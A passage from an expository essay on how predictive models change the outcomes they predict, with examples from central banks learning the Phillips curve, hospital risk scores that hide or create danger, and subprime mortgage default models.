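How often this happens depends on how quickly the government forgets old data. *Escaping Nash Inflation*, a QuantEcon lecture based on the paper, simulates 400 governments for each rate of forgetting, all starting at 5% inflation. The first escape took 77 periods on average when old records lost 2% of their weight per period, and about 400 when they lost 0.5%. Every escape led to low inflation. In one run of 20,000 periods with 2% forgetting, the inflation target averaged about 2.5% and was above 4% only 10% of the time. Cho and colleagues treat escapes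 as rare events in their mathematics, which is accurate when forgetting is very slow. At the rates economists usually assume, high inflation hardly ever lasts long.

A more flexible model helps too. If the government includes past inflation and unemployment in its equation, it can learn that inflation lowers unemployment at first but the effect later reverses. In Cho and colleagues' simulations, such a government escaped sooner at every rate of forgetting.

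Forgetting did not help the airline, because the airline estimated only a level of demand. The government estimates a slope, so any change in its target provides information about the target's effects.

But escapes don't have to be temporary. Christopher Sims and Heetaik Chung had earlier simulated governments that escaped once and then kept inflation low, apparently for good. As QuantEcon explains, Sargent and Noah Williams later traced the difference to what the government assumes about how the coefficients in its model change over time. We can't tell from the theory alone whether low inflation will last.

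### Two accounts of the American disinflation

US inflation was low around 1960, climbed to more than 10% in the 1970s and fell abruptly in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker chaired the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed). Sargent and Söderström compare two explanations. Both assume that the natural-rate theory is true but differ on how policymakers came to act on it.

On the *persuasion* account, which Sargent calls the triumph of natural-rate theory, policymakers first believed in a lasting trade-off and raised inflation to exploit it. Academic economists then developed the natural-rate theory and convinced them that only low inflation was worth aiming for. This is the more popular account among economists. Its weakness, which Kydland and Prescott identified, is that a government that understands the theory still needs a way to commit to low inflation, and Sargent and Söderström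 say commitment mechanisms are rare in practice. Concern for its reputation could keep a government from inflating, but the theory of reputation allows so many outcomes that it predicts very little.

On the *refitting* account, which Sargent calls the vindication of econometric policy evaluation, policymakers never gave up the Phillips curve. They kept re-estimating it and resetting their targets while ignoring expectations, the practice Lucas condemned in his critique. As inflation rose, the estimated trade-off got worse, until even the wrong model implied that they should lower inflation.

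To test this, Sargent fed US data into the model and calculated what a government that kept refitting it would have chosen. The results matched actual inflation poorly, and even the better version, which predicted inflation from unemployment, was far off between 1973 and 1990. But a government using that version would have chosen to lower inflation when it began to climb in the late 1970s, and one using the other version would have done so even earlier. Sargent counts these misses in favour of the refitting account, since the method would have produced better advice than the common view at the time that disinflation would harm the economy too much.

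This is good evidence that refitting a Phillips curve could have produced sound advice. It is much weaker evidence that the Fed was following such advice, because the recommendation to disinflate came before the Fed began to disinflate. Sargent and Söderström hope that the refitting account is wrong, because if it is right, the same process will eventually lead policymakers to raise inflation again.

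### Estimating what policymakers believed

In *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, Sargent, Williams and Zha (2004) tried to recover the Fed's changing beliefs from monthly data for 1960 to 2003. Their model Fed predicts unemployment from current and past inflation and past unemployment, but leaves out expectations. It assumes the coefficients drift over time, so it updates them every month and picks the inflation rate that looks best under the new estimates. The researchers estimated how much drift the Fed must have assumed for its choices to match actual inflation.

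The fit was much better than in Sargent's earlier attempt. One-month inflation forecasts were typically off by 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for a standard statistical model that used 13 months of past data. According to the estimates, shocks in the early 1970s made the Fed believe that keeping inflation at 2% would require much higher unemployment. In the early 1980s, the Fed came to believe that it would require almost no extra unemployment, and inflation came down.

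The researchers then replayed history with the same shocks but fixed beliefs:

- With the beliefs of January 1964, the country would have avoided much of both rises in inflation in the 1970s.
- With those of December 1973, inflation would have stayed around 10%.
- With those of October 1979, inflation would have fallen to 5% by 1986 but then tended to rise again. The experience of disinflation seems to have changed the Fed's beliefs further and helped to keep inflation low.

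These results support the idea that changing estimates drove policy, but not the idea that the economy was stuck in a self-confirming equilibrium. The estimated effect of unexpected inflation on unemployment was close to zero, so in the long run the Fed would have found almost no trade-off to exploit, and inflation would have settled at 2.24%, just above the 2% target. Sargent and colleagues concluded that movements into and escapes from such an equilibrium were not the main forces behind US inflation. On their estimates, the high inflation of the 1970s came from temporary misjudgements after particular shocks.

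The fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the Fed's beliefs to explain its choices. They used 42 numbers to describe how uncertain the Fed was and how it thought its coefficients drifted. The model did beat the statistical models on a measure that penalises extra parameters. But when they estimated the drift from the Phillips curve alone, without requiring it to explain policy, the model missed both inflation peaks of the 1970s. The account works only if the Fed reacted very strongly to the latest data. Sargent and colleagues found support for this in transcripts of Fed meetings and in large revisions to the Fed staff's main model, but those revisions date from 1996 to 2003, long after the period in question.

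In Giorgio Primiceri's rival account, policymakers underestimated both the natural rate of unemployment and the persistence of inflation. Suppose the natural rate is 6% but the Fed thinks it is 4.5%. When unemployment is 5.5%, the Fed sees room for expansion, although unemployment is already low enough to push inflation up. If the Fed also thinks that most of a rise in inflation will fade within a year, it has little reason to act. By the time it recognises that inflation is persistent, bringing it down seems to require a large rise in unemployment, so the Fed delays further.

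In Primiceri's account, policymakers let inflation rise by mistake, not in an attempt to lower unemployment. Refitting also has a better outcome, because the government eventually learns how persistent inflation is. Sargent and colleagues object that people's expectations in this model don't respond directly to the government's decision rule. That is a real gap, but the model explains why well-meaning policymakers would have been slow to act, and it reproduces the broad movements of inflation and unemployment.

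Timothy Cogley and Sargent offered another explanation for the delay. In their account, the Fed weighs three models of the Phillips curve and may already consider the natural-rate model the most likely. It still hesitates because one of the other models, which it has almost rejected, predicts that lowering inflation would cause a disastrous rise in unemployment.

It is risky to match the theory of escapes to particular dates. In a Bank of England paper, *Escaping Nash and volatile inflation*, Ellison and Yates (2007) added shocks to unemployment that the government can see and partly offset by varying inflation. A government that believes in the trade-off varies inflation a lot, which makes it volatile as well as high. After an escape the government stops doing this, so the level and volatility of inflation fall together, as they did in the United States. But the extra shocks also make escapes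 harder to start, so an escape is more likely when shocks are small. QuantEcon notes that the dates don't fit this prediction well, because inflation fell in 1980–82, when shocks were unusually large, and most of the decline in the size of shocks came in the mid-1980s.

### The inflation of the 2020s

The Fed did not start raising interest rates until 2022, and US consumer price inflation reached 9.1% that June, its highest rate since 1981. Sargent and Williams returned to the subject in 2025 to ask why the Fed waited. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* explains their method and reproduces much of it with public data.

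Their artificial Fed predicts inflation from the previous quarter's inflation and the *output gap*, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without strain. It re-estimates this equation every quarter, with old records losing 3% of their weight each time. It then sets the interest rate to keep inflation near 2% and the output gap small while avoiding abrupt changes in the rate. Three of its beliefs favoured waiting in 2021:

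- Inflation seemed to fade quickly. Its estimated persistence had fallen since the mid-1980s.
- The Phillips curve seemed flat, so reducing inflation by slowing the economy looked expensive.
- The economy seemed to have more spare capacity than later, revised figures showed.

There is direct evidence that policymakers held the first two beliefs. Janet Yellen, a former head of the Fed, said in 2019 that the Phillips curve had become significantly flatter since the 1960s and that inflation had become much less persistent.

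The reproduction covers only these two beliefs. Its recommended interest rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate from 1991 to 2025 and hardly changed when inflation surged in 2021. An artificial Fed with the beliefs of January 2000 would have raised the rate well above 4% before the real Fed began to raise it.

The correlation overstates how much the beliefs explain. Each recommendation starts from the actual rate in the previous quarter and includes a penalty for moving away from it, so the two series would stay fairly close even with quite different beliefs. Sargent and Williams also stopped the artificial Fed from updating its beliefs in 2020 and 2021, because the pandemic data were so extreme. This precaution is reasonable, but it rules out any change in those beliefs until 2022. The comparison with the beliefs of 2000 is more informative, because it changes only the beliefs.

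Sargent and Williams suggest that the Fed's earlier success may have produced these beliefs. When a central bank responds strongly to inflation, each rise is short-lived, and an analyst who ignores the policy will conclude that inflation fades by itself. With the numbers in the lecture, about 85% of any inflation carries over to the next quarter if the Fed raises its interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, and about 50% if it raises the rate by 3 points. After a year, roughly half of the original rise remains in the first case and 6% in the second.

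Under certain conditions, a strong response to inflation also makes the Phillips curve look flatter. The Fed's model would then be accurate as long as the Fed kept responding strongly. But the model would make a weak response to the next surge look best, and with a weak response inflation would last longer than predicted. This is a self-confirming equilibrium in which the outcome is good until a large shock arrives.

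Other explanations are still possible. QuantEcon mentions accounts in which government deficits drove the inflation and the Fed accommodated them. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2025), in *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy*, argue that supply shocks, together with public expectations that were never firmly fixed near the target, can explain much of the surge and the later fall. Their account is compatible with the one about the Fed's beliefs, since it mainly explains why inflation rose, while Sargent and Williams explain why the Fed responded late. But if expectations and supply shocks were the main causes, an earlier response might have changed less than the comparison with 2000 suggests.

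### What evidence could separate the accounts

How well a model fits inflation data can't settle the question, because several sets of beliefs lead to the same policy. Records of what policymakers thought at the time are more useful. If the persuasion account is right, Fed discussions before the disinflation should mention expectations and the need for a credible commitment. If the refitting account is right, staff estimates of the trade-off should have worsened first. If Primiceri's account is right, estimates of the natural rate and of inflation's persistence should have been too low and then risen. Christina Romer and David Romer read the minutes of the Fed's policy committee and, as Sargent and colleagues report, inferred that the committee kept to a simple kind of Phillips curve as it learned. That inference favours the refitting account over the persuasion account, although minutes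 may not record everything that influenced a decision.

Comparing countries could also help. If the natural-rate theory caused the change, central banks that had adopted it should have disinflated at about the same time, even where their own data still showed a favourable trade-off. If refitting caused the change, the timing should have followed each country's own estimates of the trade-off. The test would be hard to interpret for the 1970s because many countries had the same rises in oil prices.

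The years since the disinflation do not clearly favor either account. Inflation stayed low for a generation, as the persuasion account predicts, but it also stayed low in the simulations by Sims and Chung, in which governments only refitted their models. After peaking in 2022, inflation fell to a low of 2.3% in April 2025 but was back at 3.7% in September 2026. Supporters of the persuasion account can point to the rapid fall once the Fed acted, and supporters of the refitting account can point to the mistaken belief that the surge would be brief.

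Sims pointed out that no study up to 2005 had given a respectable measure of how uncertain we should be about which explanation is right. In principle, researchers could combine the models and calculate the probability of each given the data. They would also have to allow for changes in the economy itself, such as the oil shocks that Sargent's book deliberately set aside.

For the 2020s, one prediction is easier to check. If inflation faded quickly only because the Fed responded strongly, inflation's measured persistence should have risen after the Fed's slow response in 2021. It did rise, almost to its 1970s level, once the artificial Fed resumed updating in 2022. But successive supply shocks would also have raised the estimate.

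## What does accuracy after deployment show? The case of hospital risk models

The airline's final forecasts and the government's Phillips curve both matched the data but led to poor decisions, so a model that predicts well in use may not be helping. In medicine, a helpful model can also look inaccurate, because its predictions can turn out wrong when doctors act on them and the patients recover. Hospitals use risk models to estimate a patient's chance of death or of a complication and to help decide who gets treatment. They commonly judge these models by their accuracy.

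### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In one of the project's data sets, 1,542 of 14,199 patients (10.86%) died.

One of the methods produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was a true pattern in the records, but doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. In their judgement, asthmatic patients had usually gone straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*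 describes immediate admission only as probable.

In an invented example, 5% of asthmatic patients die when they go straight to intensive care, 25% would die if sent home, and 11% of other patients die. A model fitted to the hospital's records predicts a 5% risk for asthmatic patients. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it will send the asthmatic patients home, and 25 in every 100 will die instead of 5. Testing the model on old records would not reveal the danger, because 5% of the asthmatic patients in those records did die. The patients sent home resemble patients in the records, but few or none of the asthmatic patients in the records were treated at home, so the decision takes the hospital outside the data the model was fitted to.

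The most accurate models were neural networks, which combine many inputs in ways that are hard to inspect. The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem in them, but decided not to use them on patients because there might be similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for example if pregnant women had also received especially intensive care. The project instead used logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each characteristic a visible weight. It had picked up the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could change the weight for asthma by hand.

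Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate model that adds up separate, readable terms for each characteristic and for some pairs. It again gave a lower risk to patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can delete or change these terms. But the records don't show how dangerous asthma is without intensive care, so the expert has to supply the correct value from other knowledge.

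Whether the original model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022) considers it a good model for health insurers but not for decisions about treatment. An insurer only observes the usual care, while a doctor may change it.

### Warnings that erase their own evidence

In the pneumonia data, doctors' knowledge of asthma had hidden its danger. A successful risk model can likewise hide the danger of any warning sign it uses. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, blood pressure stays up and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

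Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 such patients have a certain warning sign. Without early treatment, half of those 20 would develop low blood pressure, as would 10% of the other 80. The hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%, and treatment prevents four out of five cases. After each new group of 100 patients, the hospital refits the model on that group.

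| | Predicted risk with the sign | Patients treated early | Cases with the sign | Cases without the sign | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | – | 0 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Original model | 50% | 20 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| First refit | 10% | 0 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Second refit | 50% | 20 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The original model predicted ten cases among the patients with the sign, but only two occurred because treatment prevented the other eight. After treatment, the sign is no longer associated with low blood pressure, because 10% of patients develop it whether or not they have the sign. Refitting the model on these records makes the sign look harmless, so the hospital stops treating patients who have it, and the eight cases return. As in the school example, keeping all the old records would not solve the problem, because some groups would still go untreated.

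The usual measure of accuracy is also misleading. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In this example, the AUC falls from 0.72 to 0.50 once the hospital uses the model. The model would look better if the treatment were less effective. If the treatment prevented only half of the cases, the AUC would be 0.61.

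*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) makes this point in general terms. The more a model and the resulting treatment improve outcomes, the faster the model appears to get worse. The paper concludes that refitting may not be the best response.

Refitting can also settle on a wrong value if doctors adjust the strength of treatment to the predicted risk. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. The refitted model might settle on a risk of 30% for this patient. The doctor then treats the patient moderately, which brings the risk to 30% and makes the prediction accurate. But the patient gets weaker treatment than a doctor who knew the untreated risk was 50% would have chosen.

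### How much accuracy refitting can cost

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated these effects in 2023 using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). The researchers varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked.

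They measured the damage mainly by *specificity*, the share of patients without the outcome for whom the model correctly raises no alarm. They held *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model catches, at 90%. There were three scenarios:

- **Refitting a model after use.** A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one refit.
- **Building a second model later.** Hospitals first used a model for kidney injury, and the researchers then fitted a new model for death. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower.
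- **Using two models at once.** Each model reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

If a model's specificity falls by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, false alarms rise from 200 to 400 per 1,000 patients who would not have the outcome.

The second scenario shows that a hospital can't protect a model just by controlling how it uses that model. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one complication may also prevent the deaths that would have followed. Signs of the complication then become less useful for predicting death, even if no model for death was in use when the hospital collected the data.

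The wide ranges reflect different assumptions about doctors and treatments, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. Real models don't always get worse. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that a Scottish model fitted once, with data up to May 2014, showed no significant loss of accuracy in tests up to May 2017. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* reports that refitting on data from 2018 and 2019 improved predictions for 2020 in every version tested. On a measure similar to the AUC, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.84 before refitting and from 0.79 to 0.85 afterwards.

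These results are compatible with the simulations, because feedback matters only to the extent that predictions change care and that care changes the outcome. Refitting can also fail for more ordinary reasons. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* found that a flexible refit can perform worse than the old score when the new data contain too few events to support its extra parameters.

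### False alarms that come true

A false warning can come true if it leads doctors to withhold treatment, unlike the cases so far, in which treatment made correct warnings look false. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) consider patients who would survive with treatment but receive only palliative care because a model predicts that they will die. Their deaths enter the records as correct predictions, and refitting the model on those records makes it predict death for more patients like them.

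Adam and colleagues simulated this with 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to death with a probability that represented how much doctors trusted the model. The researchers then updated the model on the altered records.

Without this feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one fitted only to the first two years of data, but with the feedback it did worse. Updates that used only the latest data were especially harmful, although recent data normally help a model stay accurate as medicine changes. Refitting on all the data was safer because the original, correct records still had some influence.

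In one test, the model initially raised false alarms for 20% of survivors. After each update, the researchers reset its alarm threshold to keep the rate at 20% in the available records. But some people recorded as dead in those records should have survived, so the false-alarm rate on separate, unaltered data kept rising. The AUC stayed about the same because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ranking hardly changed as more survivors crossed the threshold.

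The increase was slower when doctors sometimes overruled the model. Leaving every patient with a predicted death out of the new data also helped, and came closest to the result of removing exactly the false records. Adam and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst case. It assumes that every false alarm a doctor trusts leads to death, but in practice many of these patients would probably survive.

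### A harmful model with better accuracy

A model can do harm this way even if its original predictions were correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. A hospital that has treated all of these patients wants to spare some of them the side effects. It uses a model to predict survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good predicted chance of surviving for six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients it could help.

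Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive that long with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The new rule withholds radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, so 20 fewer patients survive for six months. The AUC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, which makes the patients easier to rank.

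Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under simple conditions, a model can harm patients without its AUC falling. Their model splits patients into two groups by one yes-or-no characteristic. The hospital treated everyone or no one before it introduced the model, and afterwards it treats only one group. The mix of patients stays the same, and in both groups some patients have the outcome and some don't. If the hospital treats the group predicted to do better, and treatment harms neither group, the AUC can't fall. The rule does harm if the hospital used to treat everyone and treatment worked for the group it no longer treats. The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the model was before the hospital introduced it.

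Under these conditions, someone who knows the old and new treatment rules can tell from the change in AUC whether the model did harm:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| No one | Patients at low risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
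| Everyone | Patients at low risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

The sepsis model belongs in the first row, where a fall in AUC means success, and the radiotherapy model in the last. In numerical experiments that made no extreme assumptions about the treatment, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. But hospitals rarely start by treating everyone or no one, and their mix of patients changes over time, so the table is more useful as a warning against relying on AUC alone than as a test of a particular model.

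Another check is *calibration*, or whether predicted percentages match what happens. Among patients for whom a calibrated model predicts 40% survival, 40% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, using a model has not changed outcomes if it was calibrated before its introduction and remains so afterwards. Either each group still gets the same treatment as before, or the treatment makes no difference to the group whose care changed.

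A calibration check would therefore reveal a problem with the original radiotherapy model, which predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. If nothing else has changed, the gap shows the size and direction of the new rule's effect. But refitting removes the gap, because the new model correctly predicts 20%. The model now passes both checks, and the hospital goes on withholding radiotherapy. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, because no patient with a fast-growing tumour gets radiotherapy, so the hospital never sees that it works.

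Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar, hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model predicts 9% for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. These patients die without ECMO, and the refitted model predicts 0%. If the machines later improve enough to save many such patients, the hospital's records won't show it. Doctors sometimes treat real patients with a poor prognosis less aggressively, and van Amsterdam and colleagues mention a score for small cell lung cancer meant to prevent futile treatment.

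### Recording treatment and predicting its effect

The first step in telling these cases apart is to record who received a prediction, what the doctor did and why. Vaid and colleagues recommend keeping these records because most of the proposed corrections require them. Balcarcel and colleagues add that if doctors usually followed a model's advice, an apparent loss of accuracy may be a sign of success.

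Records of treatment are not enough when everyone with the same prediction gets the same care. In the sepsis example, doctors treat all 20 patients with the sign, so even a complete record contains no evidence of what would have happened to them without treatment. Refitting the model only on untreated patients would not help either, because the untreated patients are the ones whose risk looked low.

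If doctors treat some similar patients and not others, an analyst can estimate each patient's risk under a stated treatment. Researchers call this *prediction under intervention*. Suppose 100 patients have the warning sign, and half of them look severely ill. Doctors treat most of these but few of the others:

| | Treated | Cases among treated | Untreated | Cases among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
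| Severely ill | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Mildly ill | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All | 50 | 17 (34%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

Overall, treated patients do slightly worse, but treatment halves the risk of low blood pressure among both the severely ill and the mildly ill. To correct the comparison, the analyst calculates how many of the 100 patients would develop low blood pressure if none were treated and if all were. Without treatment, 80% of the 50 severely ill patients and 20% of the 50 mildly ill ones would develop it, or 50 in total. With treatment, 25 would.

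This kind of model gives doctors the two numbers they need. In the radiotherapy example, it would show a gain of 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and none for slow-growing ones, which would reverse the hospital's choice. Its predictions also don't become wrong just because more patients receive treatment. This applies the second view, since it relies on treatment having the same effect when the decision rule changes.

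But the calculation works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. If nobody had recorded how ill the patients looked, the analyst would have seen only the misleading totals. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore consider randomised trials the best source of data for such models. In the pneumonia case, even complete records might not be enough, because doctors may have sent hardly any asthmatic patients home.

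### Patients without a prediction

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose keeping a *holdout set*, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients as well as they can without the score, and analysts refit the model using only these patients' records. Because the score's warnings did not affect their care, the refitted model continues to estimate the risk under ordinary care.

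The main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors prescribe it to women with high scores. The score needs updating as the population changes, but refitting it on women who took aspirin because of their scores could make dangerous characteristics look safe.

Holding patients out denies them a score that probably helps. In the pre-eclampsia case, doctors would allocate aspirin less accurately in the holdout set, and more women would develop the condition. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that every alternative also harms patients, because an outdated or wrongly refitted score leads to worse decisions for everyone, while a holdout set confines the harm to a limited group.

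In the sepsis example, using the score prevents 8 cases per 100 patients, so holding out 1,000 patients leads to about 80 extra cases. About 200 of those patients have the warning sign, enough to estimate their 50% risk with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If a health system treats 100,000 such patients between refits, the ordinary refitting in the first table would cause 8,000 extra cases in every other period. Keeping the original model would cause none, as long as the risks have not changed. The argument for a holdout set therefore depends on the risks changing enough that the model needs updating.

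Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, when risks drift over time, the total cost of a well-chosen holdout strategy grows no faster than *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of patients. The cost of using a score with a lasting error grows in proportion to *N*. With 1,000 times as many patients, the cost of the holdout strategy is therefore at most about 100 times as large, compared with 1,000 times for the score with a lasting error.

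This reply is persuasive for the population as a whole, but the people in the holdout set still bear a burden for the benefit of others. It is most convincing when the score's advantage is modest and ordinary care is good. For a patient with asthma and pneumonia, ordinary care already includes the hospital admission that the model might have prevented. The proposal doesn't require doctors to withhold a treatment they know to be effective, which would be harder to justify. A practical difficulty is that doctors who have used a score for years may remember which signs raise it and act on them in the holdout set too.

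### Trials of a model's use

None of these methods directly tests whether giving doctors the model improves patients' health. A difference in patients' health before and after the model's introduction could be due to changes in other treatments or in the patients themselves. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, which gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and not to others. Randomising whole groups avoids asking the same doctor to use the model for one patient and ignore it for the next.

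In the radiotherapy example, about 40% of patients would survive for six months in the hospitals that use the model, compared with 50% in the others. That difference would show that the model does harm, even though its AUC is higher in the hospitals that use it.

Such trials are often expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues note that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A trial also tests one version of a model used in one way, so the result may no longer apply if the hospital refits the model. A holdout set gives weaker evidence about benefit if doctors' habits carry over, but it can provide new data for as long as the model is in use.

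Regulators have paid more attention to accuracy than to these effects. The US Food and Drug Administration published principles for medical machine learning in 2021 and for planned changes to models in 2023. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the monitoring in both seems to centre on predictive performance, and a paper from the European Medicines Agency recommends monitoring only that. The radiotherapy model could pass such checks and the sepsis model could fail them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reported that the European Union required new approval for each update of a risk score, while the US approach let developers make updates without seeking approval again. They warned that errors caused by refitting could go unnoticed under the US approach.

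Research practice has a similar gap. In 2025, Balcarcel and colleagues found little evidence that risk models had improved outcomes in intensive care. They also noted that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, doesn't require researchers to report how predictions and the resulting treatment might affect a model's later performance. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) found that only a minority of the studies it reviewed linked accuracy to a possible change in treatment. In one of these, predictions of antibiotic resistance would have changed the treatment of nine of 63 patients, probably for the better in eight. But the researchers worked this out from old records, so nobody knows whether doctors would have followed the advice or whether the patients would have recovered sooner.

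## How much does behaviour shift in practice? Mortgages, schools and web search

Refitting did harm in the airline and hospital examples because travellers and doctors reacted strongly. It is hard to measure how strongly people react in practice, because predictions can also fail when the economy or the population changes for unrelated reasons.

Researchers have tried to measure how much behaviour shifts when a model is used for US mortgages, school dropout warnings and web search. Their results show how much the strength of the reaction can vary, but not how common strong reactions are, because the researchers picked settings where they had some reason to expect an effect.

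### Why mortgage lenders stopped asking questions

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with recent credit problems. In 1997, lenders sold about 30% of these loans to investors, a practice called *securitisation*. By 2006 the share was almost 85%. Many of the later loans went bad, and the models that rating agencies used had severely underestimated the defaults. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that the growth in sales was one reason for the underestimates.

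A lender can use two kinds of information about an applicant. *Hard information* is easy to document and pass on, such as a credit score or the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). *Soft information* is what a loan officer learns from an interview or a careful look at the file, such as the risk that the applicant will soon lose their job. Investors can't verify soft information, so the price they pay for a loan depends only on the hard information and the interest rate.

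Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score, but 80 of them have a 5% chance of defaulting and 20 have a 40% chance. Each loan to one of the 20 costs whoever holds it $12,000 on average. The lender can identify those 20 by interviewing all 100 applicants, which costs $50,000.

- A lender that sells 30% of its loans, chosen at random, would bear 70% of the losses on the risky ones. Interviews save it $168,000, so they are well worth the cost.
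- A lender that sells 85% would bear only 15% of the losses. Interviews save it $36,000, so it stops holding them and lends to everyone.

The default rate then rises from 5% to 12%, although neither the applicants nor their scores have changed. A model fitted to the earlier loans still predicts 5%. The interviews are like the slope of the road in Haavelmo's car example.

This can happen even when investors understand what lenders are doing. In the theory of Rajan and colleagues, investors pay less for the loans because they know lenders have stopped screening. The lower price doesn't lead lenders to resume interviews, because an investor can't tell whether a lender held one.

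### What happened to interest rates and defaults

Rajan and colleagues tested the theory on about 2.9 million subprime loans for first-time home purchases. If lenders had stopped using soft information, interest rates should have followed hard information, such as credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, more closely. Those two measures explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and almost 50% in 2006.

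Interest rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same credit score, especially when the score was low and soft information should have mattered most. This counts against the idea that cheaper funding simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, because lenders would have charged those borrowers more and the rates at each score should have spread out.

The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict whether later loans would default within two years.

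| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Rajan and colleagues ran a placebo test within the period of low securitisation to check that such models don't always fail on new loans. They used *low-documentation* loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income. Models fitted to earlier loans underpredicted the default rate in 1999 and 2000 by just under one percentage point, which was not significantly different from zero. These predictions were only one year ahead, while those in the table are up to six years ahead, so a fairer comparison is with models that the researchers refitted every year. For low-documentation loans, those models underpredicted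 the default rate by 3.4 points in 2001 and 20.1 points in 2006.

House prices are the obvious alternative explanation for the last two years. Rajan and colleagues therefore added the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which nobody could have known when the loan was made.

| Year of loan | Shortfall, model fitted on 1997–2000 | Shortfall, model refitted every year | Shortfall, refitted and with house prices |
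|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Rajan and colleagues report that about half of the refitted model's error remains. Only a third of the original model's error remains for 2005, and a quarter for 2006.

House prices may also explain some of the remaining error. The model's estimate of their effect came mainly from years when they rose, so it had to extrapolate when they fell and may have underestimated the damage. The loans from 2001 to 2004 are better evidence, because house prices did not fall nationally in the two years after those loans were made. Allowing for prices hardly changed the errors for those years, but those errors were also much smaller.

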